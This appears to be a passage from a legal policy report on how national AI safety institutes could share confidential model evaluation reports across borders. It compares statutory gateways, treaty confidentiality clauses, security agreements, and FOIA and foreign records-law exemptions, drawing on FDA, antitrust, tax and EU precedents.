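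A statutory gateway takes effect through the rules it places on the sender. It can make a transfer unlawful unless the recipient has first given certain assurances. Section 708(c), for example, requires a written agreement in which the foreign government commits to protect the information until the company that owns it permits disclosure in writing or the US Secretary of Health and Human Services declares a relevant public health emergency.

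Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) gave such an undertaking in 2017, and the text appears in FDA's *The United Kingdom Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency*. The MHRA certifies that it has legal authority to protect what the FDA sends. It promises not to disclose trade secrets until one of the two events in the statute occurs, and to use trade secrets from inspections of drug facilities only for civil and administrative regulation. It undertakes to report court and legislative demands promptly, as the FDA does in its commitment to the Europeans. It also promises to report any change in British law or policy that would affect its ability to meet these commitments.

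The document ends with the same disclaimer of legal obligation as the FDA's commitment. Congress seems to have expected ordinary, non-binding agreements like this one, even though the statute calls for an "agreement" containing a "commitment" and a promise without legal obligation is arguably neither. The heading of section 708(c) describes the FDA's power as authority to enter into "memoranda of understanding". The certification requirement also makes more sense if the agreement is non-binding, because an unenforceable promise depends on the recipient's own law.

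The undertaking thus has legal effect in the United States even if it has none in Britain, because without it the FDA could not lawfully send trade secrets under this gateway. In practice, the FDA would respond to a breach by no longer sharing information, and the MHRA acknowledges in the text that public disclosure could seriously jeopardise future exchanges between the two agencies.

### Gathering records for a foreign regulator

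A gateway lets an authority disclose information it already holds. If a foreign regulator wants records that a company still holds, the authority also needs a power to collect them, and the company may object that the power exists to help enforce another country's law.

A Canadian brokerage made that objection in *British Columbia Securities Commission v. Global Securities Corporation*. Investment Executive's *BCSC wins right to act on behalf of U.S. regulator* recounts that the provincial securities regulator was investigating on behalf of the SEC and that Global Securities refused to deliver its records. The dispute concerned the regulator's power under section 141(1)(b) of the province's Securities Act. In Canada's federal system, a province can legislate only on certain subjects, and the brokerage argued that helping to enforce American law was not one of them.

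A trial court dismissed the challenge in 1997, but the province's Court of Appeal ruled the following year that the section exceeded the province's powers, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *British Columbia Securities Commission v. Global Securities Corporation*. The Supreme Court upheld the section in January 2000 and published its written reasons in April.

The challenge failed because the Court considered the section to be, in substance, part of the province's regulation of its own securities industry, even though it also benefited the SEC. Helping foreign regulators encouraged them to help British Columbia in return, and the province needed that help because securities fraud crosses borders. The records could also reveal misconduct abroad by a firm licensed in British Columbia, which would be relevant when the commission decided whether the firm was fit to keep its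 licence.

The decision supports cooperation between regulators, but the question was whether the province could grant the commission an express statutory power to demand records for a foreign counterpart. The Court did not hold that an agency without such a power could make the same demand. Its reasoning also depended on the commission's role as a domestic regulator that supervises licence holders. An AI institute that licenses nobody could still argue that reciprocal help improves its own work, but it could not rely on the reasoning about supervising licence holders.

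### May institute A send its report?

In the hypothetical case, A's institute needs a gateway only if some rule forbids it to send B its report containing the developer's technical details. For an American institute, that rule could be the Trade Secrets Act. Elsewhere, the restriction might come from general rules on official secrecy or from the agreement under which the developer provided the model.

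If such a rule applies, none of the four gateways helps. Section 708(c) belongs to the FDA and concerns drugs. The banking directive covers supervisory information, and the British financial gateway covers information that regulators received under financial legislation. The Enterprise Act is open to public authorities more generally, but only for information that its secrecy provisions cover and for purposes such as enforcing consumer law or investigating crime. B's institute wants the report so that it can understand a model's weaknesses, and none of these gateways permits disclosure abroad for that kind of research. A legislature would have to write a gateway for AI bodies, as the EU did for the authorities covered by Article 78 of its AI Act.

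The remaining option is consent. If the developer agrees in writing to let A send the report to B, the main objection to the transfer disappears, unless a separate rule, such as one on national security, forbids it. The technical details might include the secrets of another company, such as a supplier of chips or training data. In that case, A's institute should obtain that company's consent too, as the British rule on double consent suggests. The consent should also state what B may do with the report and whether B may show it to anyone else, since no statute will set those limits.

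A could try removing the developer's details and sending only general findings. Section 348 permits summaries that reveal nothing about a particular person, and a similar approach might work for an institute whose rules are no stricter. But few companies build the most advanced models, so a description of an unreleased model's unusual weaknesses might identify its developer. B's experts could instead read the report at A's offices, an arrangement similar to the FDA's exception for visiting scientists. They would still need the developer's consent, but B would not receive a copy that somebody could later demand or leak.

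A's institute may therefore send the full report unless a law or contract forbids it, in which case it needs the developer's consent. This gives the developer a veto that companies do not have under a statutory gateway. The FDA can warn a certified foreign government about a dangerous drug even if the warning reveals the manufacturer's trade secrets and the manufacturer objects. A's institute could not do the same for a dangerous model, and the more damaging the report is, the more reason the developer has to refuse.

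## Treaty clauses

A treaty clause can give country A a claim against country B under international law if B's institute mishandles A's report, because the state itself promises confidentiality. Country A would have no such claim under a memorandum, which creates no legal obligation, or under a statutory gateway, which mainly regulates the sender.

### How a treaty binds a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (Trans-Lex, 1969) sets out the basic rules for treaties in general. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A narrow exception applies if a state's representative concluded the treaty in obvious violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may do so. The United States has never ratified the convention, but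 it accepts many of its rules as customary international law, which states must follow even without a treaty.

Suppose country B has promised in a treaty, without qualification, to keep country A's reports secret, and one of B's courts then orders B's institute to give a report to a litigant. The institute must obey, but country B will then have broken the treaty, because its courts, like the institute, are part of the state. Obeying the same order would not necessarily break a promise made in a memorandum like IOSCO's.

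Article 27 helps the sender only if the recipient's state has broken a treaty obligation, and states can agree to weaker obligations. The 1999 *Agreement on Mutual Antitrust Enforcement Assistance* between the United States and Australia commits each country to confidentiality "to the fullest extent possible consistent with that Party's laws". A disclosure that the recipient's law compels may therefore comply with the agreement.

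A sender could argue that a more specific sentence in the same article imposes a stricter duty, because it requires both countries to keep evidence confidential and does not repeat the reference to domestic law. But the words "in particular" introduce that sentence, which suggests that it illustrates the general duty and has the same limit. A sender that wants the full benefit of Article 27 needs a clause that lists its exceptions and does not defer to the recipient's law.

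### Why a binding treaty may still need a statute

International law requires a state to meet its treaty obligations but lets it decide how. In Britain and Australia, ratifying a treaty does not by itself change domestic law, because the government concludes treaties and ministers could otherwise legislate without parliament. An official in either country therefore cannot rely on a treaty clause as a legal right to withhold a document unless an act of parliament gives the clause effect. Courts may interpret an ambiguous statute consistently with a treaty, but they will not set aside a clear statute.

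Some other constitutions give treaties more direct effect. In Switzerland and the Netherlands, a treaty can become part of domestic law without a separate act, although courts will apply a clause directly only if it is precise enough. American law takes a middle position. The Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties bind the country internationally but cannot be enforced in its courts until Congress legislates.

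Even with a treaty, an exchange may need legislation in both countries, and whether the recipient can rely on the treaty to refuse a records request depends on its own law. For this reason, the agreement between the United States and Australia depends on statutes in both countries, and it expressly does not require either country to act inconsistently with them.

### The American act of 1994

Competition authorities investigate cartels and review mergers, so they hold price lists, customer records and internal plans that a company's rivals would like to see. Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that being unable to discuss such information with foreign authorities had severely limited cooperation, according to an FTC statement. The US Congress responded to this problem with the *International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994*.

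Once an agreement is in force, the Act allows the Attorney General and the FTC to give evidence to a foreign competition authority. It lifts several secrecy rules for this purpose, including the ban on the FTC publishing trade secrets. The American authorities may also gather new evidence for their foreign counterpart, by court order if necessary, even if the conduct under investigation would be legal in the United States. The Act excludes some material, notably the filings that companies must make before large mergers, certain grand jury records and classified information.

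Congress prescribed much of what an agreement must contain. The foreign authority's secrecy laws must protect the evidence at least as well as American law does, and the agreement must cite those laws and the penalties for breaking them. The foreign authority must promise to return the evidence when its case ends. Before each transfer, the American agency must determine that the authority can and will meet the agreement's confidentiality requirements, and that the transfer is consistent with the public interest. Courts may not review these determinations, so a company that distrusts the foreign authority has little chance of stopping a transfer by challenging them.

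Section 8(b) makes it illegal under US law for the American agencies to disclose evidence they receive if doing so would violate the agreement. The exception is disclosure to a defendant in a federal case who has a right to see the evidence under federal law.

The Act does not require a treaty, however. A written memorandum of understanding also qualifies, and the Attorney General and the FTC may jointly conclude one with a foreign authority. A memorandum with the required contents would apparently have the same force in American law as a treaty, even if it bound neither country internationally. Within the United States, then, the statute protects the evidence, and a treaty adds an obligation to the other country.

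### The agreement with Australia

The 1999 agreement was the first under the Act, according to the US Department of Justice's *Attorney General Signs Antitrust Assistance Agreement with Australia* (1999). Either country may refuse a request if helping would break its law, exceed its available resources or be contrary to its public interest, but it must first consult the other and then explain its refusal.

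The obligations become stricter once a country accepts information. The sender may attach conditions on use and disclosure, and a recipient that accepts the evidence on those terms must comply with them. The recipient may use the evidence only for the case and purpose named in its request, unless the sender consents in writing to another use. It must also oppose third parties' applications for disclosure as far as its own law allows.

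The rule on notice is also firmer than in IOSCO's memorandum. If the recipient brings a competition case and its law entitles the defendant to see the evidence, the recipient must tell the sender at least ten days before disclosing it. If a court order makes that impossible, it must give notice as soon as it can.

Each country describes its secrecy laws and penalties in an annex, much as IOSCO's applicants do in their questionnaires, and confirms that they are adequate. With each request for help, the requesting authority must also give a written assurance that these laws have not changed significantly.

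### Why so few agreements followed

Thirteen years after Congress passed the Act, Australia was still the only partner. The Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Report and Recommendations* attributed this partly to two of the Act's requirements. Agreements must be reciprocal, and, as the commission read the Act, they must let the foreign partner ask permission to use American evidence outside competition law. The partner would therefore have to let American authorities make similar requests about its evidence. Canada's Competition Act was an obstacle because it requires a foreign state to undertake to use Canadian evidence only for the purpose for which it was requested.

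Two commissioners thought the Act already accommodated such differences, and its text partly supports them. Any wider use requires the sender's prior written consent, which the sender is never obliged to give. A cautious government could therefore sign an agreement and refuse every request for wider use. But this might not satisfy a law like Canada's, which requires the undertaking in advance. The commission recommended that Congress make the provision on other uses optional. The official compilation of the Act shows no amendment since 1994.

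The commission also listed other possible reasons. Some countries' laws prevented them from sharing confidential evidence, and countries that did not treat cartels as crimes may have feared that their evidence would support American prosecutions. Other governments had less need of an agreement, because merging companies often consent to an exchange and countries with criminal competition laws could already use their mutual legal assistance treaties, which cover criminal investigations. Australia did not enforce competition law through criminal prosecution at the time, so such a treaty would not have helped it. This may explain why it signed an agreement when others did not.

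The Australian agreement was still the only one of its kind in September 2020, when competition authorities from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand adopted a cooperation framework. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Multilateral Mutual Assistance and Cooperation Framework* (2020) consists of a memorandum and a model agreement. The authorities intended the framework as the basis for further agreements, according to PYMNTS's *FTC & DOJ Sign Antitrust Cooperation Framework*. For Canada, the US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Cooperation Agreements* page lists general cooperation agreements from 1995 and 2004, but no mutual assistance agreement like Australia's.

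The small number of agreements suggests that governments find it hard to agree on binding terms and can often manage without them. It does not show that treaties protect secrets badly, because none of the reasons the commission gave concerns leaks. IOSCO's non-binding memorandum attracted far more signatories, but the comparison is imperfect because securities regulators cannot usually count on the consent of the people they investigate and so need formal arrangements more.

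### Whose standard of secrecy applies

In 2005 the OECD adopted best practices for exchanging information in cartel investigations. According to the International Competition Network (2018), these call for safeguards in any treaty or domestic law that authorises the exchange of confidential information. Treaties differ in whose rules provide those safeguards.

The simplest treaty clauses apply the recipient's own secrecy rules. Under Article 26(2) of the OECD's Model Tax Convention, a template for bilateral tax treaties, a tax authority must keep foreign information secret just as it would information obtained under domestic law. It may disclose the information only to people and bodies concerned with tax matters, including courts, unless both countries' laws allow another use and the sender agrees. Staff can follow one set of secrecy rules for all their files, but the level of protection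 varies between countries and falls if the recipient's legislature weakens its rules.

The OECD also developed a multilateral convention on tax assistance together with the Council of Europe, described in International Tax Review's *Australia ratifies multilateral tax cooperation agreement*. Its Article 22 starts from the recipient's domestic standard too, but lets the sender specify safeguards that the sender's own law requires for personal data. This protects individual taxpayers more than companies with trade secrets. Both tax texts protect trade secrets chiefly by allowing a state to withhold them, so they are a poor model for exchanges meant to share technical details.

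The EU and Switzerland combined domestic secrecy rules with a list of permitted uses. The text attached to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2012) requires each competition authority to keep what it receives confidential under its own legislation. The Commission was satisfied that the Swiss rules were comparable to the EU's. An authority may use evidence from the other's investigation only to enforce its competition law against the same or related conduct. It must also oppose applications for disclosure from third parties or other authorities.

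The treaty allows exceptions for obtaining court orders in public enforcement, for companies that need to see the evidence against them and for courts hearing appeals. It also allows disclosure that is indispensable under a law on access to documents. Even when an exception applies, the recipient must ensure that business secrets remain fully protected.

The agreement also forbids either side to use the information to punish individuals. This removes the fear of criminal prosecution that may have deterred some potential partners of the United States. The two sides gave up little by accepting this limit, because their competition authorities could fine only companies. The authorities may not even discuss what a company revealed when confessing to a cartel in exchange for leniency, unless the company agrees in writing. Without that rule, a company might hesitate to confess in one jurisdiction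 because it feared the consequences in the other. Any body that depends on voluntary disclosures from companies has a similar reason to let them control which of those disclosures it sends abroad.

The American act of 1994 instead makes the sender's law the minimum standard, so a foreign authority must protect American evidence at least as well as American law would. This protects the sender from a recipient with weak secrecy laws, but fewer countries can qualify.

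The Chemical Weapons Convention uses common rules in place of either country's standard. International inspectors who visit commercial chemical plants under the convention could easily learn a company's production methods. The convention's Confidentiality Annex therefore requires the organisation that employs them to classify sensitive information by level and to give staff access only if they need it for their work. Staff sign individual secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. Member states must handle information from the organisation according to the level it has assigned.

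Under common rules, a document keeps its classification when it passes from the organisation to a member state, and officials do not have to compare national laws to decide how to store it. But the system needs an organisation to classify the documents, train staff and investigate breaches. This would be expensive for two regulators that exchange a few reports a year, although they could adopt common markings and handling instructions without creating an organisation.

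### General security agreements

A general security agreement obliges two governments to protect each other's classified information. Typically, the recipient must give the information protection equivalent to the sender's, limit access to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work, get consent before passing it to a third country, and report losses. Some agreements cover only military information, while others apply to classified material from any part of government. Because these agreements bind the governments, an agency does not have to negotiate its own promise of secrecy, but it needs cleared staff and secure premises.

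Many such agreements also require the recipient to respect private rights, such as patents and trade secrets, in the information it receives. However, a general security agreement covers a company's secret only if the government has classified the material containing it.

Commercial value is not a ground for classification. The American act of 1994 excludes evidence that the government keeps secret "in the interest of national defense or foreign policy", so Congress treated classified and confidential evidence as separate categories. To be classified under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, information must also belong to the US government, be under its control or come from work done by or for it. A manufacturing method in a company's own files would not usually meet these conditions.

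In the hypothetical case, A's government might classify the part of the report that explains how the model could help someone build a weapon. It would find it harder to justify classifying the developer's training methods or ordinary faults in the model. American officials may not classify information to prevent its release if national security does not require protecting it. Classification would also make the report harder to use, because engineers at B's institute, and perhaps at the developer, would need clearances to read it.

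### The cost of a binding promise

An agency usually needs its government's authority to conclude a treaty. The 1999 agreement between the United States and Australia was signed by Attorney General Janet Reno, the chairman of the FTC and the Australian Treasurer. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, lists it as a treaty. In the United States it is an executive agreement, according to *Executive Agreements Database* by Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, meaning that the executive branch concluded it without the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for treaties in the American sense. International law does not make this distinction, so a government can sometimes bind the state without going through the slowest domestic procedure.

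The agreement with Australia took effect five years after Congress passed the Act. The draft *Agreement between the United States of America and Australia* (1997) dates from April of that year. The two governments signed the final version on 27 April 1999, and it took effect on 5 November, as recorded in the US Department of State's *Agreement on Mutual Antitrust Enforcement Assistance* (1999). Some delay was unavoidable because the Act required the Attorney General to publish the proposed text for comment at least 45 days before concluding the agreement.

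The EU and Switzerland took almost three years to bring their competition cooperation agreement into force after they finished negotiating it. The talks ended on 7 December 2011, after ten rounds. The Council of the European Union (2013) authorised signature on 22 April 2013, and the two sides signed on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Cooperation agreement between the EU and Switzerland* (2013). The European and Swiss parliaments then had to approve the agreement, according to WiredGov's *European Union and Switzerland sign Cooperation Agreement in Competition Matters* (2013). Swiss voters could also have demanded a referendum, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competition law cooperation agreement EU-Switzerland* (2012). The agreement entered into force on 1 December 2014. Because the EU and Switzerland are neighbours with similar competition laws, other treaty partners might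 take longer.

Such scrutiny has drawbacks, but it lets companies whose secrets may go abroad comment on a published draft, and it lets legislators insist on safeguards. Regulators can adopt a memorandum without giving either group that opportunity.

Amending a treaty can be almost as slow as concluding it. An amendment to the agreement between the EU and Switzerland must go through the same approval procedures as the original, unless the parties agree otherwise. The United States must publish proposed changes to its agreement with Australia for another 45 days. Meanwhile, the law that a treaty describes may change. The Australian annex, as signed, cites the Trade Practices Act 1974, which Australia renamed in 2011, and a secrecy offence that it repealed in 2018. The agreement requires the countries to notify each other of significant changes and consult about whether to amend the text, but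 the annex does not update automatically.

Ending a treaty can be much easier than concluding one. Either the United States or Australia may end their agreement on 30 days' notice, the same period as in the IOSCO memorandum, while the EU and Switzerland chose six months. A binding agreement may therefore not last, and disputes unrelated to the agencies can threaten it. In August 2019, during a trade dispute with Japan, South Korea announced that it would end the two countries' agreement on protecting military information. It suspended that decision in November, hours before the agreement would have expired.

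Treaties differ on what happens to exchanged information after termination. The United States and Australia agreed to keep it confidential and to return evidence, with exceptions for material that has become public in legal proceedings. The proposed EU-Switzerland agreement has no equivalent provision, so companies depend more on general treaty law and the recipient's own secrecy rules.

Governments can make amendments easier by putting the main commitments in a treaty and letting agencies settle the details. Australia and Japan did this when their competition authorities signed a cooperation arrangement that built on their countries' 2015 economic partnership agreement. The head of Australia's authority said it was the first arrangement to let the Japanese authority share confidential information without a company's waiver, according to CPI, a competition-law news service. The agencies could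 change their procedures without renegotiating a trade agreement, but they first needed their governments to conclude one with a suitable competition chapter.

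## Public records requests for information received from abroad

Suppose a journalist in country B requests a report that country A's institute sent to B's institute. Records laws give the public access to documents that government bodies hold, generally including those received from abroad. Under a clause like IOSCO's, B's institute would warn A's institute of the request, but it could refuse the request only under an exemption in country B's law.

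### Why a promise is not enough in the United States

Under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal agency must release requested records unless one of nine exemptions applies, and the requester can sue if it refuses. A promise of secrecy to a foreign government is not one of the nine, and the Supreme Court held in 1989 that courts may not create exemptions that Congress did not write into the Act. The nonprofit publisher Tax Analysts relied on that ruling in its *Memorandum in Opposition*, a 1998 brief in a long dispute over tax treaties. If a promise were enough, an agency could exempt any document from the Act by promising someone not to release it.

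The FDA's rules follow the same principle. *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the agency's communications with foreign officials the same status as those with any member of the public, apart from listed exceptions. One exception covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the foreign officials obtained. The FDA gives these the same protection as if the company had submitted them directly.

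### Exemption 4 and the company's secrets

If B were the United States, its institute would probably turn first to Exemption 4, which protects proprietary information. The exemption's trade-secret category might cover little of A's report. According to the Department of Justice guide, the federal appeals court in Washington requires a direct relationship between a trade secret and the process of making a product. In a case about airbags, the court held that a product's features and performance are not trade secrets. Most of the report's material on the model's behaviour under test would seem to concern performance, but the developer's training methods could qualify as trade secrets.

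The rest of the report must be commercial or financial, come from a "person", and be privileged or confidential. It is uncertain whether safety findings are commercial. In 1987 the Washington court treated safety reports from a nonprofit body in the nuclear industry as commercial because releasing them could materially affect the fortunes of its member utilities. The full court later set that decision aside on other grounds but agreed on this point. In 2023, however, the court held that the information must itself have a commercial function or nature, and that commercial consequences alone are not enough. A developer could argue that a list of its model's weaknesses meets this test because engineers use such findings to improve a commercial product. A court might instead decide that the list would merely embarrass the company.

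The word "person" causes less difficulty. It excludes federal agencies but covers foreign governments, according to training slides from the Department of Justice. Analysis by A's institute therefore counts as information from a person. An American agency's analysis would qualify only to the extent that it summarised or reformulated what a company had supplied.

The Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. For more than 40 years, courts had generally asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. According to slides from the Department of Justice, the government urged the Court to drop that test and argued that information could be confidential either because its owner keeps it private or because of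 how the agency receives it. The Court dropped the test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

The Court did not decide whether such an assurance is always necessary. The Justice Department's later guidance, quoted in Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, treats privately held information as confidential if nothing suggested, when the owner submitted it, that the government would publish it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019) concluded that agencies do not currently need an assurance.

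A memorandum binds nobody, but it is still useful under Exemption 4 because B's written promise to A is good evidence of an assurance of privacy. It cannot, however, make information commercial. The Washington court held in 2002 that an agreement between federal and state agencies to collect data did not automatically make the data commercial.

Since the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, the agency may withhold most kinds of exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Lower courts have been trying to reconcile that law with *Argus Leader*, according to Castellano (2022), so the decision did not necessarily end arguments about competitive harm. The agency must also release any parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so the journalist might receive a redacted report.

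A different exemption covers classified information. Executive Order 13526 presumes that unauthorised disclosure of information that a foreign government supplied in confidence would damage national security. An agency with classification powers could therefore protect some foreign reports by classifying them.

### Exemption 3 and three protective statutes

Exemption 3 offers firmer protection. It covers information that another federal statute exempts from disclosure. According to the Department of Justice, that statute must leave the agency no discretion over withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or identify particular types of matter to be withheld. If such a statute covers a record, the agency does not have to show that the information is commercial or that its release would cause harm.

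Congress tightened Exemption 3 in the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009. According to the Department of Justice, any statute enacted since then must specifically cite the exemption to qualify under it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* attributes the change to widespread concern that agencies would use the growing number of statutory exemptions to wrongly withhold information.

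Three statutes protect information received from foreign regulators under Exemption 3. The oldest, section 24(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, dates from 1990 and covers foreign records held by the SEC. It applies only if the foreign authority has stated that publication would violate its own law and the SEC obtained the records under a memorandum or other authorised procedure.

In 2006 Congress gave similar protection to the federal banking agencies, including the Federal Reserve Board. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with foreign supervisors*, the foreign authority must make its statement in writing, and the American agency must itself determine that the authority acted in good faith. The agency may receive the information under a memorandum "or other similar arrangement", so the document does not need a particular title.

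The FDA's provision, section 708(b) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, dates from 2012 and covers only information about drugs. The information must concern the inspection of a facility, form part of an investigation, warn the United States that it may need to investigate, or concern a drug with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to health. The foreign government must have supplied it voluntarily on condition that the FDA not release it to the public, and a written agreement must cover it. The foreign government need not show that publication would violate its own law.

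Section 708(b) is also the only one of the three with a time limit. The written agreement should specify how long the protection lasts. If it doesn't, the U.S. Code limits the protection to 36 months. Other exemptions, including Exemption 4, can still apply after the protection ends.

None of the three statutes lets an agency withhold information from Congress. The SEC and the banking agencies may also comply with American court orders in cases that the United States or the agency brought. The FDA's exception covers information that any federal court orders it to disclose. This exception cannot sensibly be read to let a journalist get around section 708(b) just by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, because the court would first have to decide whether the information was exempt.

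### How a memorandum triggers statutory protection

Under the securities and banking statutes, a memorandum can have a legal effect that its signatories could not have created themselves. If a foreign regulator sends the SEC records under the non-binding IOSCO memorandum and makes the required statement about its own law, section 24(d) protects the records from public disclosure, and American courts must enforce that protection. Congress created the protection, so it applies even though neither regulator could enforce the memorandum against the other.

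Protection also depends on the sender's own law. A foreign securities regulator with no secrecy law could not truthfully tell the SEC that publication would violate the law that applies to it. A's institute would probably be in the same position if only a contract with the developer required it to keep the report secret. The institute could promise confidentiality and ask for it in return, but its report would not be protected even if country B had a statute like section 24(d).

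A statute can also fail to qualify under Exemption 3 because it does not cite the exemption. In July 2010 Congress provided that nobody may compel the SEC to disclose privileged information from a foreign securities or law enforcement authority if the authority represents in good faith that the information is privileged. This provision does not require a memorandum. But its text in the U.S. Code does not cite Exemption 3, as statutes passed after the 2009 Act must do to qualify. The provision therefore probably does not qualify, and the SEC would need another exemption to refuse a records request for the information.

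### Why Congress protected tax treaty information

Exemption 3 mentions statutes but not treaties. Because the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, an agency could argue that a treaty's secrecy clause has the same effect as a statute. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, made this argument in the 1990s.

Tax Analysts had sued for memoranda in which IRS lawyers gave legal advice to field staff. After the Washington appeals court ruled in 1997 that the memoranda were subject to disclosure, the IRS released them but removed material from 29 of them, saying that tax treaties required secrecy. It removed the names of countries and some legal analysis as well as facts about taxpayers. Tax Analysts objected that a treaty is a contract between sovereign states, whereas a statute sets rules for society. It also argued that the secrecy clauses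 were not self-executing, meaning that courts could not apply them until Congress legislated. According to Tax Analysts' brief, a senior IRS lawyer testified that he and a colleague had devised the IRS's treaty argument for the lawsuit. The IRS had not asked the 11 countries concerned whether they shared its interpretation.

The Joint Committee on Taxation's *JCT Reports on Confidentiality and Disclosure Provisions* (2000) found that existing law already protected information about a taxpayer's liability, even if it had arrived under a treaty, but that the position was "less clear" for other treaty information. The committee's staff recommended that Congress confirm that tax treaties qualify under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, reasoning that a government that has promised secrecy to a treaty partner in good faith must be able to keep its promise.

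In December 2000, while the lawsuit was still pending, Congress enacted section 6105 of the Internal Revenue Code, which forbids disclosure of "tax convention information" with four exceptions. One exception allows disclosure to people and authorities entitled to the information under the treaty. Another lets the Treasury Secretary release information that does not relate to a particular taxpayer, but only after consulting the other country and determining that release would not impair tax administration. The IRS argued in a February 2001 brief that secrecy was therefore the default, since it needed a formal determination to release such information but not to withhold it.

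In another case, the publisher Tax Analysts asked for records of meetings at which American officials discussed tax administration with Japan, Australia and Canada, and of similar meetings with Britain, France and Germany. The IRS processed about 57,000 pages but withheld some of the material. In *Tax Analysts v. Internal Revenue Service* (2002), Judge Urbina upheld the refusal under Exemption 3 and the new section 6105. Tax Analysts argued that the treaties protected only taxpayers' information, but the judge held that the protection extended further. Tax Analysts had withdrawn an earlier motion as moot because of section 6105, so the judge did not have to decide whether a treaty could count as a statute.

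This history leaves open whether a treaty clause without a matching statute is enough to withhold records under American records law. An agency that relies on the clause alone may have to litigate the question, and if it loses, the United States may have to break its treaty. The risk has probably grown since 2009, because even a court that treated a treaty as a statute might expect one made after that year to cite Exemption 3.

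Section 6105 also makes the form of the agreement less important. It covers bilateral agreements on exchanging tax information, which the United States can conclude without Senate approval, as well as formal tax treaties. The IRS can cite the tax code to refuse a request for records received under either.

### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain, Canada and Australia each have a general exemption for information that a foreign government supplied in confidence. An institute in one of these countries could use it without a statute specific to its field. An American institute would have to show that the information was commercial or classified, or find another exemption.

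| Provision | What it covers | Weighed against the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Freedom of Information Act 2000, section 27(2) | Confidential information obtained from another state | Yes. The authority may withhold it only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure |
| Canadian Access to Information Act, section 13 | Information obtained in confidence from a foreign government or one of its institutions | No. The authority must refuse, but may release the information if the foreign government consents or has made it public |
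| Australian Freedom of Information Act 1982, section 33(b) | Information that a foreign government or its authority communicated in confidence | No. The authority may refuse without weighing the public interest, but the Act does not forbid it to release the document |

Under the British provision, information remains confidential while the terms on which the authority obtained it require secrecy, or while the circumstances make it reasonable for the other state to expect secrecy. The terms do not have to be legally binding, so a memorandum could satisfy this part of the test as well as a treaty could, and even a covering letter might be enough. In Canada and Australia, too, a written arrangement serves mainly as evidence that the information arrived in confidence.

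But a memorandum or treaty does not remove the British public interest test. If B were Britain, the journalist could argue that people using the developer's products need to know about the model's weaknesses. B's institute would answer that other governments would stop sending such reports if it disclosed them. A's institute could not be sure in advance which argument would win.

British financial regulators have stronger protection, because section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that another enactment forbids them to disclose, with no public interest test. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 is one such prohibition, and it can cover files that the Financial Conduct Authority receives from abroad. In Britain, therefore, whether a secrecy statute applies matters more than whether the information came under a memorandum or a treaty.

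An institute without such a statute might instead use section 41, which exempts information obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a person could sue over. This exemption has no separate public interest test either, but courts consider the public interest when deciding whether a breach of confidence claim is valid.

### The European Union

Regulation 1049/2001 governs access to documents held by the main EU institutions, whether they wrote or received them, and agencies such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) apply it too. An EU body must refuse access if disclosure would undermine the public interest in international relations, and no competing public interest can override this exception. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires release.

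An EU body must consult a foreign government about whether to release a document that government supplied, unless the answer is clear. The EU body makes the decision, and it needs the originator's consent only for certain classified documents. If B's institute were an EU body, it could argue that publishing A's report would discourage A and other countries from sharing information and so damage international relations. A memorandum would support this argument by showing what A expected.

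A treaty could better protect the information from disclosure, because the EU's international agreements take precedence over its regulations. But the treaty's confidentiality clause would have to be strict enough. The clause in the EU's competition agreement with Switzerland makes an exception for laws on access to documents.

Companies cannot assume that an EU body will treat a whole document as secret. In *PTC Therapeutics International v. EMA* (2020), another company had asked the EMA for a clinical study report on PTC's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The EMA decided to release most of the report but removed some passages, including references to PTC's discussions with the FDA about the study's design. PTC argued for a general presumption that such reports are confidential.

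The EU Court of Justice rejected the argument, holding that an EU body may rely on a general presumption for some kinds of document but does not have to. A company that objects to release must explain how disclosing particular passages would harm its commercial interests, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable. A foreign authority that sends a company's secrets to an EU body would therefore protect them much better by identifying the sensitive passages and recording the company's reasons for secrecy than by marking every page "confidential".

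Regulation 1049/2001 does not apply to national supervisors, which answer records requests under national law. But EU financial directives require them to keep professional secrecy. The Court of Justice considered how far this secrecy extends in two cases about Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that had defrauded its clients. Investors sought files from BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor.

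In *Altmann* (2014), the Court held that BaFin could invoke professional secrecy even though the firm was in liquidation and its managers had received prison sentences. In *Baumeister* (2018), it held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it is not public and its release would be likely to harm the person who supplied it, a third party or the proper functioning of supervision. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the company that relies on them shows that they are still an essential part of its own or a third party's commercial position.

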